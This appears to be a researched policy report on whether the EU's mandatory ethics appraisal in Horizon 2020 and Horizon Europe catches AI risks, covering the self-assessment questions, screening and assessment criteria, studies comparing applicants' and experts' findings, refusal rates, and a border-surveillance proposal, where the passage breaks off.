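# Does mandatory ethics review in EU-funded research projects catch real AI risks?

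## How EU research funding comes with ethics review

The European Union funds research through framework programmes. Since 2007 these have been FP7 (2007–2013), Horizon 2020 (2014–2020) and the current programme, Horizon Europe (2021–2027). The European Commission, the EU's executive, has proposed a successor for 2028–2034, whose draft articles appear in EU Monitor's *Artikelen bij COM(2025)543* (2025). The law behind Horizon Europe, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/695* (2021), provides about €86 billion for civil research and innovation, including an indicative €13.5 billion for digital technology, industry and space. Defence research has its own regulation and a budget of about €9.5 billion, and the civil programme's ethics articles do not cover it.

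The EU gives out most of its research funding as grants. The Commission, or an agency acting for it, publishes a call for proposals, and outside scientists judge the proposals it receives. The applicant is usually a consortium, a group of universities, companies and public bodies that signs one grant and carries out the project together. A standard consortium needs at least three independent organisations from three different countries, at least one of them in an EU member state. Some grants, such as those of the European Research Council, can go to a single institution.

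Research proposals for EU funding go through an ethics appraisal. Applicants assess the ethics issues in their own proposal, outside experts review it before anyone signs the grant, and for some projects the review continues during the work. Artificial intelligence has had its own heading on the ethics form since 2021. Judging whether the procedure catches real AI risks requires knowing what it was designed to look for and what evidence there is of its results.

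### Why a funder reviews ethics

Universities and hospitals commonly have their own research ethics committees, and the EU procedure does not replace them. Participants in EU-funded projects must still obtain, before the relevant work starts, every approval that national and local committees or data protection authorities require. The EU review therefore adds a second layer of review, which needs to be justified.

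The Commission has given several goals for ethics review. Hirsch, Zilgalvis and colleagues, in *Ethics of Clinical Trials in Children*, a Commission presentation from the early years of FP7, wrote that it should assure citizens and decision-makers that EU-funded research meets the highest ethical standards, and help researchers do excellent work. In the European Commission's *The Ethics Appraisal Scheme in Horizon Europe* (2021), a briefing for applicants, the key goal is still trust in science and innovation. FFG's *Ethics Assessment* (2023), a briefing from Austria's research promotion agency, puts protection from harm first. A review could meet one of these goals and not another, for example by reassuring the public without preventing any harm.

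There are practical reasons too. A university committee reviews only its own university's part of a project, while the consortium may also include a software firm in one country and a police force in another. Such committees also traditionally review only research on human subjects, according to *Looking before we leap?*, the Ada Lovelace Institute's British study of how they handle AI. A team that trains a model on existing data may therefore never come before one. The institute also found that consistent decisions are harder when projects are spread over several sites or shared between public and private partners.

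The problem is most acute in research outside Europe. Hirsch and colleagues described a 2005 proposal to extend a survey on how contraception affects families to villages in Ethiopia and the Gambia. The applicants had no authorisation from ethics committees in either country, and teachers were to choose which children took part. The EU's reviewers saw a clear risk that the children would be stigmatised, without a clear benefit to the local population, and the Commission rejected the project.

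### The legal duty

Article 18 of the European Union regulation bars the programme from financing human reproductive cloning, heritable changes to the human genome, and the creation of embryos solely for research or to obtain stem cells. It also bars funding for anything that every member state prohibits. The named exclusions all come from biomedicine, and none is a field of AI research.

Article 19 requires funded work to comply with ethical principles and with EU, national and international law, with particular attention to proportionality, privacy, data protection, physical and mental integrity, non-discrimination, the environment and health. Participants must provide an ethics self-assessment of "all the foreseeable ethics issues related to the objective, implementation and likely impact" of their activities. The words "likely impact" matter for AI because they extend the duty beyond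 the conduct of a study to its effects on people outside it. The Commission must then screen proposals systematically and send those with serious or complex issues to a deeper assessment. On paper, it must reject or terminate any project that turns out to be ethically unacceptable. The article also protects the confidentiality of exchanges between applicants and reviewers.

Signing the grant also makes this a contractual duty. Article 14 of the model grant agreement, the European Commission's template (*HE MGA*, 2026), requires participants to meet "the highest ethical standards" and respect EU values such as human dignity, equality and the rule of law. If they breach these obligations, Article 14 allows the grant to be reduced, and a later chapter allows it to be suspended or terminated.

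### The stages and who acts at each

The European Commission briefing and the University of Ljubljana's *Guide on Ethics Appraisal Procedure in Horizon Europe* (2026), written for the university's researchers, describe the same basic sequence of steps.

| Stage | Who acts | What can come out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ethics self-assessment, submitted with the proposal | The applicants | A table of yes/no answers and, after any "yes", an explanation |
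| Ethics screening, during or soon after the scientific evaluation | At least two outside ethics experts | Clearance, conditional clearance, or referral to an ethics assessment |
| Ethics assessment, before signature | A panel of about five outside experts | Clearance, conditional clearance, a request for more information or a second assessment, or (after a second assessment) refusal |
| Advice during the project | An independent ethics advisor or board, appointed by the project | Advice to the project and reports to the funder |
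| Ethics check | The funder's project officer or ethics officer, with expert help where needed | Preventive or corrective measures |
| Mid-project ethics review | A panel of up to five outside experts | The same measures, after a deeper examination |
| Ethics audit | The Commission, after a substantial breach | In severe cases, a smaller grant or termination |

Conditional clearance is approval that depends on the project meeting stated conditions. After a screening, the usual condition is that the project appoint an ethics advisor. After an assessment, the experts can write ethics requirements, which become contractual duties. For instance, a project may have to change a method before signing the contract or submit copies of consent forms by a certain month. The applicants' self-assessment also becomes part of the contract.

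Few projects go through every stage of ethics review. Proposals involving human embryos or embryonic stem cells automatically receive an ethics assessment. An AI proposal receives one only if the experts who screen it find its ethics issues serious or complex, so the review of most AI projects depends heavily on the applicants' own account and the judgment of the first two readers.

### From embryos to data to AI

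The procedure took shape around biomedicine. The rules for FP6, the 2002–2006 programme, required the Commission to review ethically sensitive proposals, "in particular" those using human embryos and embryonic stem cells (text in Times Higher Education's *Ethical legislation and conventions*). When the Commission published its plans for FP7, many observers wanted to know how it would handle ethical issues such as the funding of embryonic stem cell research, according to *Commission clarifies its ethical framework for research*, from the EU's research news service, CORDIS.

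Reviewers were spending much of their time on personal data well before AI was added to the ethics form. Hirsch and colleagues found that 11% of funded FP6 projects went through ethics review. Biomedicine and genetics made up 45% of those, and information and communication technology 8%. But in the proposals that panels reviewed in 2006, data protection was the most common sensitive issue, arising in about 54%. Embryonic stem cells came up in about 6%.

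Casiraghi and Van Dijk (2024) trace that history in *Ethics reviews in the European Union*, an article in the journal *Law, Innovation and Technology*. They describe it as "co-production", a term from the social study of science for institutions and knowledge that shape one another as they grow. In their account, the Commission standardised its ethics procedure as the framework programmes developed, while data protection law and discussion of AI risk influenced both each other and the procedure. They also ask what this means for the EU as a sponsor of technology and how much it constrains researchers in practice. In a doctoral thesis, Casiraghi (2024) describes this as part of a longer pattern in which the EU, since the 1990s, has turned to ethics experts and advisory groups to balance innovation against differing European values, earlier over biotechnology and now over AI.

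The present rules show both influences. *How to complete your ethics self-assessment*, the European Commission's official guide for applicants, lists the processing of "special categories of personal data", a term from data protection law, as its first example of a significant or complex issue. The Commission also announced Horizon Europe's procedure as a shift to a "risk-based" approach, which it called "trust-based" as well. Under Horizon 2020, experts at the screening stage wrote binding requirements for the issues they found. They now flag the issues and leave the project to deal with them under existing law, unless the issues are serious or complex. This lets reviewers concentrate on the hard cases, provided that the experts at the screening stage can identify them.

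The same reform added AI as a category. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Mechanisms to prevent unethical research and funding* (2020) lists eleven fields that Horizon 2020 reviewers checked, and AI is not one of them. The closest is "other ethics issues", with examples ranging from nanotechnology to "the creation of androids and cyborgs". A year later, the new table listed AI eighth and marked it as new.

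Ethics reviewers stopped assessing dual use, meaning results with both civil and military applications, as they began assessing AI. A declaration by the applicant is now enough. Scientific evaluators have also taken over checking whether research is exclusively civil. The rules are still changing. In June 2026 the European Commission changed the ethics section of the model agreement's annex for calls that allow dual use.

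### Four kinds of AI risk

"AI risk" covers problems that have little in common, and a procedure can be good at one and blind to another.

Harm to research participants is the most familiar risk. A project that records volunteers' faces and voices to train a classifier can mislead them about the purpose or leak the recordings. Ethics committees have dealt with similar problems for decades.

Harm to the people a system is later used on is different, because they are not in the study and sign no consent form. A recruitment tool may reject applicants because of their ethnic origin, or a clinical decision aid may work badly for some patients. The European Commission used both kinds of tool as examples when it introduced the AI category.

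Misuse means using research results to do harm, including harm to human rights. Horizon Europe divides the review of misuse risks between two procedures. A separate security scrutiny covers possible use by criminals or terrorists, or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Ethics experts review surveillance technology that could curtail civil liberties and profiling that others could use to harass or stigmatise a group.

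Dangerous capabilities and loss of human control are mainly concerns about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the research that produces them. A model might be able to break into computer networks unaided, or its developers might be unable to reliably correct or stop it. These risks overlap somewhat with misuse, but a model can have a dangerous capability that nobody abuses, and developers can lose control of a system without anyone intending harm.

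These risks are harder to identify from a proposal the further they lie from the study itself. The plan describes the participants, usually with a number attached, and reviewers can work out who the later users might be from the project's stated purpose. But nobody involved knows who the misusers will be, and developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, long after the pre-signature review has ended. Lukaševičienė, Aliukonis and colleagues (2026) also discuss timing in *Ethical Challenges of New Technologies and Insights from Research Ethics Experts*, where they compare one-time committee review with models that add monitoring after approval. They think traditional ethics governance struggles with emerging technologies, including AI in health.

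### Noticing, changing, preventing

The claim that ethics review "works" can mean at least three things: that reviewers identified a risk, that a project changed its work because of the review, or that the review prevented harm to people. Each needs different evidence, and adding a document to the project's file doesn't count as changing the work.

One case that Hirsch and colleagues presented is unusually far along this scale. A 2005 proposal on preventing coeliac disease, a disorder in which gluten damages the gut, was to involve 1,000 infants and 16,000 schoolchildren, with biopsies for children who had a family history of the disease. The ethics panel estimated that about 160 children would get no direct benefit but bear more than a minimal burden, which would breach the Council of Europe's Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine. The lead scientist changed the design to get the funding.

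The panel noticed a risk and the project changed. The review probably also prevented harm, since the children at risk could be counted from the project plan. But a local committee applying the same convention might have raised the same objection a few months later. The Commission's officials also chose this case to illustrate their procedure, so it doesn't show how often such cases occur.

It is generally hard to show that ethics review prevents harm, because there is no good comparison group. Under Horizon 2020, the Commission extended ethics review to all proposals considered for funding, which left no unreviewed projects. Under FP6, close to nine in ten funded projects were not reviewed, but reviewers were given the sensitive proposals. Comparing harm in the two groups would therefore mostly show how risky the research already was, since a study of sick children carries more risk than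 a study of steel.

Avoided harm also leaves no record, since a biopsy that never took place produces no complaint. Deterrence is equally hard to see. If a consortium drops a face-recognition experiment before applying because it expects trouble from the reviewers, it does what the procedure's designers would want, but the reviewers never learn of it. Counts of what reviewers did will miss such cases and so understate the effect of review. They can just as easily overstate it, because they count a requirement to submit a consent form the same as a requirement to redesign a study.

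## The self-assessment: what applicants are asked about AI and what they miss

Applicants first fill in the ethics issues table, which has nine headings: human embryos, research participants, human cells and tissues, personal data, animals, work outside the EU, environment and safety, AI, and anything else. Applicants who answer "no" throughout do not have to explain anything, and the reviewers have to find any problems themselves by reading the scientific description.

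### The AI questions

The proposal form has only one question on AI, according to the European Society of Endocrinology's page *Artificial Intelligence in Horizon Europe proposals*. Applicants state whether their activity involves "the development, deployment and/or use of Artificial Intelligence". Those who tick "yes" must explain whether this could raise concerns about human rights and values, and how they will address any such concerns.

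The more specific questions are in the European Commission's guide for applicants, whose current version dates from July 2021. The guide also serves the EU's defence fund, and its questions about weapons apply only there. These are the ones for Horizon Europe:

| Question | What a "yes" obliges the applicant to explain | What the applicant provides or keeps on file |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the activity develop, deploy or use AI? | How people will learn that they are dealing with AI, what it can and cannot do, and how it reaches decisions; how the project avoids bias in data and algorithms; how it respects fundamental rights; the ethics risks and the measures against them | Where relevant, a detailed risk assessment with a mitigation plan, and ethics approvals |
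| Could the system stigmatise or discriminate against people? | The measures against bias, discrimination and stigma | No extra document |
| Does it interact with, replace or influence human decision-making? | How humans keep meaningful control over the most important parts of the decision; how the people affected will learn of the AI's role | Where relevant, information sheets and consent forms |
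| Could it harm society or the environment, through its intended use or "plausible alternative uses"? | Why the project needs this technology; the risks, and the measures against them from the research phase until after deployment | In serious or complex cases, an algorithmic impact assessment or human rights assessment |
| Does it raise other ethical issues, such as covert or deceptive AI, addictive design or lifelike humanoid robots? | How the project will deal with them | A detailed risk assessment with a mitigation plan |

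Suppose a consortium wants to train a model on hospital records to decide which emergency patients a doctor sees first. It would answer "yes" to at least the first three questions and would have to explain what it will do if the records under-represent some groups of patients, whether a nurse can overrule the ranking, and how patients will find out that software ranked them. These are good questions, and a team that had not thought about them would have to do so before submitting. Most concern future patients, whom the older heading on research participants would largely not cover.

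The opening question, though, covers any use of AI, including tools that the project did not develop, so a historian who transcribes letters with off-the-shelf software ticks the same box as the triage team. As more researchers use AI, reviewers learn less from a "yes" and must rely more on the applicant's explanation.

The phrase "plausible alternative uses" is the closest these questions come to addressing misuse. Horizon 2020's table had a separate heading for misuse, but in the current guide it is a "crosscutting" issue without a checklist. Applicants should consider whether their results could cause harm if modified or enhanced, or could be used for unethical purposes, and then describe any problem under whichever heading fits. Suggested remedies include using dummy data and publishing only part of the results.

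Applicants who cannot yet identify their system's risks may instead describe how they will detect and deal with them later, or explain why they need no such procedure. This may be the only honest answer for a system whose abilities become clear only in training. But it is also easy to write, and reviewers must then assess a promise rather than a risk.

The European Commission softened one passage of the guide in July 2021. The first version, from March, listed AI aims and designs that "may be inherently problematic and could not be funded", including systems that risk deceiving people, creating addiction or contributing to misinformation. The July version kept the list but dropped the words "and could not be funded". Read literally, the original would have ruled out many projects, since almost any chatbot carries some risk of deceiving someone. But the change left AI applicants with no equivalent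 of the firm exclusions that apply to embryo research.

### What ethics by design means in practice

The Commission recommends that AI projects follow "ethics by design". Under this approach, developers treat ethical principles as specifications from the start, as they would speed or accuracy, instead of looking for problems once the system is running. Dainow and Brey (2021) set out the method at the Commission's request in *Ethics By Design and Ethics of Use Approaches for Artificial Intelligence*. They turn six principles (human agency, privacy, fairness, well-being, transparency, and accountability with human oversight) into requirements, then attach tasks to six phases of a typical development project, from setting objectives to testing.

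As part of the first phase, the triage model's team would ask patients and nurses what could go wrong, and change the aim if necessary. While specifying requirements, the team would check whether its preferred technique can explain the model's decisions, which some deep learning methods do poorly. The design would include logs of how the system handles data and an interface that leaves staff a real choice. The team would check data sources for bias before using them, and check the data again after importing it, because importing can alter data in unexpected ways.

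In the Commission presentation *Ethics Appraisal Procedure*, Fernandez-Ranada (2026) suggests "counterfactual evaluation" for the detailed development phase. In the triage case, the team could change only a patient's recorded sex and see whether the ranking changes.

Dainow and Brey set stricter requirements when more is at stake. Software that approves loans must be able to explain each decision, while software that manages appointments needs less transparency. A voice-controlled machine that could hurt someone needs a voice-activated emergency stop. They write that the project "should not proceed" if the system's aim is fundamentally incompatible with the principles.

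Many of these tasks are concrete enough for a reviewer to ask about. But the method is voluntary, and the note is explicitly not official EU guidance. Most of the work also happens after the team has submitted its proposal, so the reviewers see only a plan. The note is also rough in places, and its privacy section still contains what looks like a comment from a reviewer, who begins "I think that the section will be of added value" and asks for advice tailored to different types of data.

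### Technical robustness

When the European Commission introduced the AI heading in 2021, it initially left technical robustness to the scientific evaluators, who judged it as part of "excellence", one of their three scoring criteria. The Commission told ethics reviewers to take that judgment into account. Robustness here includes resistance to attack, fallback plans, general safety, accuracy and reproducibility, so it covers much of what an engineer would mean by safety.

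Since the 2025 calls, most projects no longer have to demonstrate that their AI is robust. Evaluators assess robustness only where the call topic requires it, according to *Horizon Europe Proposal Evaluation* (2025), the European Commission's standard briefing for evaluators. *Horizon Europe Calls 2025*, a factsheet from the Austrian agency FFG, lists this among several changes meant to simplify applications. *PF* (2025), a blog post for candidates for the EU's postdoctoral fellowships, notes that applicants must still declare AI in the ethics table.

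The documents are not quite consistent. The November version of the European Commission's *Evaluation Form* (2025) for the EU's rail research partnership still has evaluators judge robustness whenever a proposal involves AI, and the 2021 ethics guide still has applicants demonstrate it. But under the briefing, scientific evaluators need not comment on ethics. An ethics reviewer could still object that a medical classifier fails on noisy data, but in many calls nobody is now specifically assigned to check robustness.

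Even where evaluators score robustness, they must judge the proposal as submitted and may not recommend changes. An ethics requirement can lead to a better design, whereas a weak answer on robustness can only lower the score and perhaps lose the project its funding.

### Guidance since 2021

In a March 2026 presentation, Fernandez-Ranada still referred applicants to the July 2021 guide. One of the presentation's slides on AI contained only the words "Coming up".

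The Commission did update other AI guidance that spring. Civil Today's *Updated guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026) reported a new version of the Commission's "Living Guidelines" in May. These guidelines cover researchers' own use of generative AI and do not replace the questions in the self-assessment. For example, researchers should verify the sources and factual claims in its output, according to Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's *The European Commission has updated its Living Guidelines*.

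The July 2021 guide predates ChatGPT by more than a year, and its AI section does not mention generative or general-purpose models. It describes the EU's AI Act as a proposal and recommends a voluntary checklist until the law takes effect, although the Act entered into force in August 2024. The questions about bias and human control are still useful because they apply to almost any system, but the guide gives little help to an applicant who wants to know what to write about a large language model.

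Eurostars, an EU co-funded programme for small and medium-sized firms, has its own version of the guide, *How to perform your Ethics Self-Assessment* (2025), from Eureka, the network that runs the programme. This version adds the AI Act and a fuller account of robustness, and it keeps separate headings for dual use and misuse. It also accidentally reverses one of the Commission's instructions, so that AI systems must "not prevent possible limitations on human rights and freedoms".

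### What applicants leave out

Two studies have compared what applicants declare with what ethics experts find. Both use Horizon 2020 records, which predate the AI heading, and both have authors who worked for the EU agency that manages many of the grants.

*Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* (Buljan, Pina and Marušić, 2021) examines proposals that received conditional clearance for individual fellowships, doctoral training networks and European Research Council grants. The fellowships and networks belong to the Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions, the EU's scheme for training researchers and helping them move between countries. The data cover calls from 2016 to 2019 for the fellowships and networks, and from 2017 to 2019 for the European Research Council grants. The main text gives the total as 4,936 proposals, which matches the sum of the three samples.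 The abstract mistakenly gives 3,546, which is the number of proposals that needed no conditions.

In these proposals experts named more than twice as many issues as applicants did:

| Field | Issues applicants declared | Issues experts named | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Life sciences | 3,719 | 7,652 | 2.1 |
| Social sciences and humanities | 2,916 | 6,055 | 2.1 |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 1,367 | 4,576 | 3.3 |

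The last row is the most relevant here because Buljan and colleagues counted the panel for information science and engineering in that group. Its threefold gap is weak evidence that computer scientists overlook what their systems might do to people, because most of the issues in this field concerned work with non-EU countries and environment, health and safety. Those two categories also showed the largest gaps overall, and Buljan and colleagues note that both are "more legal in nature" and require permits and other paperwork. It may still be true, as they suggest, that engineers don't realise that testing a prototype or a piece of software on people raises ethics issues.

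The median number of issues per proposal stayed about the same from call to call, and Buljan and colleagues conclude that applicants were not getting better at spotting them. They also found that the number of issues an applicant declared in a category was the best predictor of how many the experts named in it, explaining 19% of the variation. This could be because riskier projects have more issues for both applicants and experts to find, or because reviewers look hardest in the categories where applicants have already declared issues.

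*Ethics appraisal procedure in 79,670 Marie Skłodowska-Curie proposals* (De Waele, Wizel and colleagues, 2021) covers that scheme for the whole of Horizon 2020. Applicants declared at least one ethics issue in 43% of the proposals. De Waele and colleagues describe the differences between applicants' and experts' assessments as slight. Applicants under-declared personal data and environmental issues in some types of grant, but they declared animals more often than the experts did. One explanation in the paper is that applicants tick the animal box even when they will only reuse published data or existing tissue.

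The two results conflict less than they seem to. Buljan and colleagues counted issues in the proposals where applicants and experts disagreed. The percentages in De Waele and colleagues' tables add up to 100 for each year, so they are shares of all issues counted, not of proposals. If experts flag far more data protection issues, the share for animals falls even if the number of animal flags stays the same. In the raw counts, applicants declared about 155 animal issues per 1,000 submissions, while experts flagged at least 190 per 1,000 screened proposals. This comparison is rough, since one proposal may collect several flags and experts screened only the better-scored proposals, but the apparent reversal for animals may come from how De Waele and colleagues present their numbers.

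The same data offer a more direct measure, the outcomes for applicants who declared no ethics issues. Experts screened 6,240 such proposals with a recorded outcome. They attached at least one requirement to 2,721 of them (44%), and cleared the rest. The experts therefore disagreed with the blank table in 44% of cases, including some where the proposal lacked only a document.

Applicants hardly ever declared the categories closest to AI misuse. In about 79,000 proposals over seven years, they declared potential misuse 259 times and dual use 140 times. Experts flagged misuse 195 times and dual use 163 times, although they screened fewer than a fifth as many proposals. Per proposal, experts flagged misuse about four times as often as applicants declared it, and dual use about six times as often, but each in only around one proposal in a hundred. Applicants' declarations of misuse rose from 10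 in 2014 to 64 in 2020, while experts' flags fell from 32 to 14. With numbers this small, it is hard to say whether the experts were becoming less alert or the research less worrying.

### Small firms and AI projects

Fellowship holders and research council grantees mostly work at universities, which often have ethics offices. Eurostars gives some idea of how companies manage. ZSI's *Ethical reviews in evaluation procedures boost quality and trust* (2021) summarises a report on the Eurostars ethics review and includes an interview with Davide Delaiti, one of the report's three authors. The report draws on data from twelve calls, a survey of participants and ethics experts, and a workshop.

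Delaiti says that Eurostars participants still underestimate ethics issues, and that small firms often lack the resources and knowledge to handle them. Consortia that include better-resourced organisations such as universities receive fewer requirements. Participants and experts agreed that the review improves the scientific quality of the projects it affects. Their agreement is weaker evidence than a record of changed projects would be, because it is opinion and Eureka's own staff wrote the report.

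Delaiti also thinks the review may have become too focused on legal compliance, especially with data protection law. Some of the experts wanted to spend more time on areas where the law is missing or unclear. AI was one of those areas in early 2021, before the AI Act.

Before Horizon Europe's AI calls, SHERPA, an EU-funded project on the ethics of AI, wrote the recommendation *Promote Ethics by Design through creation of Ethics for AI Training*. SHERPA argued that researchers building AI systems with EU money lacked ethical awareness and guidance, and warned that the EU could therefore fund projects that damage human rights. It asked for training, an AI requirement in the self-assessment, and evidence of ethical use in the section on societal impact.

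The self-assessment now includes the AI requirement, and Dainow and Brey built partly on SHERPA's work, which answers the complaint about guidance, at least as of 2021. Adding a question to a form does not show whether researchers have become more aware. SHERPA, which had guidelines of its own to offer, also argued for its recommendation without counting the projects that went wrong.

### Does the gap carry over to AI?

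It is tempting to conclude that AI applicants miss half the risks, or two-thirds if they are engineers. The studies do not support that.

Both papers treat the experts as correct, and neither is based on a reading of the proposals. An issue that an expert named therefore counted as a miss even when the applicant had reasonably considered it irrelevant. De Waele and colleagues think this happens. They describe the demands on data protection as possible "overkill" and would move most of that work out of ethics review. The comparison also can't detect issues that both sides overlooked, because these look like agreement. De Waele and colleagues judge the procedure for research on humans "sufficient" partly because applicants and experts flagged that issue about equally often, but both groups could be wrong.

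The twofold gap also comes from a selected sample. Buljan and colleagues excluded the 42% of proposals that experts had cleared or found free of issues, and chose the rest because applicants and experts had differed on them. The gap would presumably be smaller across all proposals. Their data also lack the fellowship and network proposals that went to a full ethics assessment, which were probably the hardest cases.

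The counts also don't show why an applicant left a box blank. Buljan and colleagues attribute the blanks to a lack of awareness and recommend training. But declaring an issue means more writing and possibly more scrutiny, so some applicants may know about a problem and hope that nobody asks. Training would not help much with those applicants. De Waele and colleagues note, however, that declaring an issue has no effect on the scientific score, which removes one reason to hide it.

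The bigger difficulty is that both studies count ticked boxes, while AI also calls for an explanation. The AI box is hard to get wrong, since a team generally knows whether it is using AI. Applicants are more likely to fall short in the explanation, for example by discussing consent at length and never considering who else might use the system. In a count of ticked boxes, that proposal would still be a perfect match between applicant and expert. The low numbers for misuse are probably the best guide to what such explanations leave out, because assessing misuse also requires applicants to imagine what other people might do with the results.

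Better evidence would come from Horizon Europe's own records, which include the AI heading, but Fernandez-Ranada's presentation gives no figures on how often applicants declare AI or experts flag it. Eurostars offers weak evidence that AI has become a more common ethics issue. Delaiti's 2021 list of the programme's most common ethics issues did not include AI, and Eureka's 2025 guide has almost the same list with AI added. But both lists include human embryonic stem cells, which are rare in the Marie Skłodowska-Curie data, so the lists may not be based on counts.

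## Screening and assessment: how proposals are judged and how often one is refused

In Horizon Europe, two outside ethics experts read most of the proposals that score well enough for funding, and a larger panel examines those they refer. Outright refusals are extremely rare. That could mean that reviewers fix problems before they become grounds for refusal, or that reviewers miss the problems.

### Two readers, then a panel

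Some proposals never reach the two experts. The University of Trento's *Linee guida DSRV EthicsHE PI 2023* (2025), a guide for its researchers, describes an optional pre-screening. If at least two evaluators, who may be the funder's own staff, confirm that a proposal raises no ethics issues, it is cleared. The European Commission had announced full screening for all proposals when it introduced the procedure in 2021. Pre-screening carries some risk, because under Horizon 2020 experts often attached requirements to proposals whose applicants had declared no issues.

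All other shortlisted proposals go to screening, except those involving human embryos or embryonic stem cells, which go straight to assessment. According to *Ethics in Horizon Europe* (2022), the European Commission's training slides for ethics experts, the two experts who screen a proposal read its scientific description and work plan as well as its ethics section. They list every ethics issue that applies, then decide separately whether any is serious or complex.

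Applicants often provide too little information for experts to judge a proposal. According to the slides, experts can then require an ethics advisor or a later check if the gap doesn't concern anything serious. If it does, they refer the proposal for assessment and ask the applicants for more information. In borderline cases, the decision depends on how well the applicants have dealt with the issue, so a careful self-assessment can keep a moderately risky AI project from being referred for assessment. This rewards good preparation but also good writing, and the two can be hard to tell apart in a proposal.

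At least four outside experts carry out an ethics assessment, according to Fernandez-Ranada. They go through the whole ethics table again and write requirements for the issues the applicants have not handled satisfactorily. They may also ask for more information, but only if the applicants can easily gather it.

This first panel cannot refuse a proposal. It can only send the proposal to a second assessment, and only in exceptional cases where the experts cannot write a suitable list of requirements. The second assessment can declare the proposal ethically unacceptable.

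Whether a panel refuses a proposal depends less on how serious a problem is than on whether conditions could fix it. Suppose a model for ranking emergency patients systematically underrates the elderly. That could kill people, but the panel could require the team to test for the fault and correct it, then let the project go ahead. But if a system were meant to score citizens' loyalty, no condition would make its purpose acceptable. Even excellent reviewers would refuse few proposals under these rules.

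Time pressure probably also encourages the Commission and applicants to settle on conditions, because a second assessment delays the grant agreement further. The Commission normally has eight months from the call deadline to sign a grant, though it may take longer when a proposal goes to assessment.

### What counts as serious or complex

A proposal meets the Commission's criteria if the research could violate fundamental rights, cause significant harm, affect very many people, or combine several issues that make one another worse for a vulnerable group. It also meets them if it carries a high risk of misuse and nobody can find adequate measures to contain it, or if scientists and ethicists widely dispute the whole field.

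Two other criteria concern the applicants. Experts should refer a proposal if they gravely doubt the team's ability to reduce the risks, or if the proposal shows a serious lack of awareness of key ethics issues. The second criterion helps guard against thin self-assessments, since a team that overlooks an obvious danger gives the experts a reason to examine the proposal more closely.

The European Commission slides give three examples for AI. The projects in the right-hand column are invented illustrations.

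| Example in the criteria | A project it might cover |
| --- | --- |
| Surveillance that is not necessary or proportionate in a democratic society, for instance because it is indiscriminate or lacks safeguards | Cameras that identify everyone who crosses a city square |
| Social scoring, or automated profiling of behaviour or psychology, that could violate dignity or lead to stigma or discrimination | Software that predicts from social media posts which asylum seekers will go into hiding |
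| Systems that could have significant negative effects on society or the environment, through their intended use or plausible alternative uses | A text generator that others could use to flood local news with invented stories |

The surveillance example is partly circular. It covers only disproportionate surveillance, but proportionality is what a panel would need to examine. The two screening experts must therefore form a view on proportionality, the hardest question, before they can pass it on to a panel.

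The third example is so broad that it could cover almost any capable language model. The criteria mention effects on democracy, the media, the labour market and educational choices, but set no threshold for "significant". A pair of experts could therefore defend referring most general-purpose AI projects or hardly any, depending on how cautious they are. There seem to be no public figures on how often experts refer AI proposals.

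Some AI projects may reach the panel through data protection instead. The criteria in that area include "intrusive methods of data processing", such as data mining and web crawling. Read literally, this covers a team that collects web pages to train a language model. The panel would then see the project because of how the team gathered its data, although it could also raise other issues.

The Commission also tells experts not to refer standard practices that already have a clear legal and ethical framework. Local committees and national authorities can handle an ordinary clinical trial, for example. By the same reasoning, experts should be more willing to refer new kinds of AI research, where legal and ethical norms are weaker.

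### What screening experts can no longer write

Horizon 2020 usually had one expert at screening and three or more at assessment, according to De Waele and colleagues. Horizon Europe has more experts at both stages, but those at screening can no longer write ethics requirements.

According to the slides, experts who clear a proposal may not include comments or recommendations in their report, except to explain "other" ethics issues, describe an advisor's duties or give the reasons for a later check. The Commission also asks experts not to put specific requirements in those texts.

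A screening expert might notice that the emergency-ranking team has no plan to test its model on patients over 80. Under Horizon 2020, the expert could have required a test plan by the sixth month. Now the expert can clear the project without mentioning the test, require an advisor for the whole project, or send the proposal to a panel of at least four people. Clearing the project does too little, and a panel may seem excessive for one missing test.

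The Commission says that projects still have obligations when the ethics review sets no requirements. These come from the self-assessment, the project description, the experts' summary report and the grant agreement. This works well for risks the applicants have described, because their promises become binding. If they left a risk out, they made no promise about it, so their remaining obligation is mostly the general duty to behave ethically.

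A good reason for the change was that dropping routine requirements, especially on data protection, could give experts more time for difficult cases. But the reform also removed an easy way to fix specific, moderately serious problems, which are probably common in AI projects.

### How often reviewers refuse a proposal

The largest public record covers the Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions under Horizon 2020. Adding up the outcomes that De Waele and colleagues list gives this picture:

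| Outcome, 2014–2020 | Proposals | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clearance without conditions | 4,089 | 27.8% |
| Conditional clearance | 8,275 | 56.2% |
| No clearance | 1 | 0.007% |
| Incomplete data | 2,359 | 16.0% |
| Total screened | 14,724 | 100% |

Reviewers denied clearance to one proposal in seven years. Its applicants had declared ethics issues, but the paper does not explain why they were refused. The incomplete records may include other refusals. De Waele and colleagues also could not reliably tell which proposals had gone to a full assessment, so the refusal rate among the hardest cases is unknown.

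By contrast, two-thirds of the proposals with a recorded outcome received ethics conditions, and the share was higher for grants to institutions than for individual fellowships.

These grants mostly pay for fellowships, training and staff exchanges, so they provide little evidence about large consortia that build technology for the police or border guards. In *EMERALD*, an investigation for the advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch, Chiusi (2024) asked the EU's Research Executive Agency about border-security proposals. The agency reported one refusal on ethical grounds under Horizon 2020 and none under Horizon Europe by the end of 2023.

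AlgorithmWatch's policy brief *No Access to Border Tech* counts 49 border technology projects that the EU funded with more than €250 million between 2014 and 2022. One refusal against 49 funded projects is a far higher rate than one in 14,724. But the higher rate doesn't show that reviewers were stricter about human rights at the border, because the refusal was about military use, and experts never flagged a lack of civil focus in the Marie Skłodowska-Curie proposals.

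The brief's statement that only one proposal "has ever been rejected on ethical grounds" is too strong. The Marie Skłodowska-Curie record contains another refusal, and the Commission rejected the 2005 proposal for a survey in Ethiopia and the Gambia after its ethics reviewers objected. AlgorithmWatch's evidence supports only its narrower claim about border security. The Commission does not seem to publish a refusal count for the whole of Horizon 2020 or Horizon Europe.

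### EMERALD

EMERALD was a proposal for an 18-month maritime surveillance project, and its consortium asked for nearly €6 million. The system would have combined data from patrol boats, satellites, and flying and underwater drones. The consortium planned to test it in four settings, including drug trafficking, sea rescue and terrorist operations.

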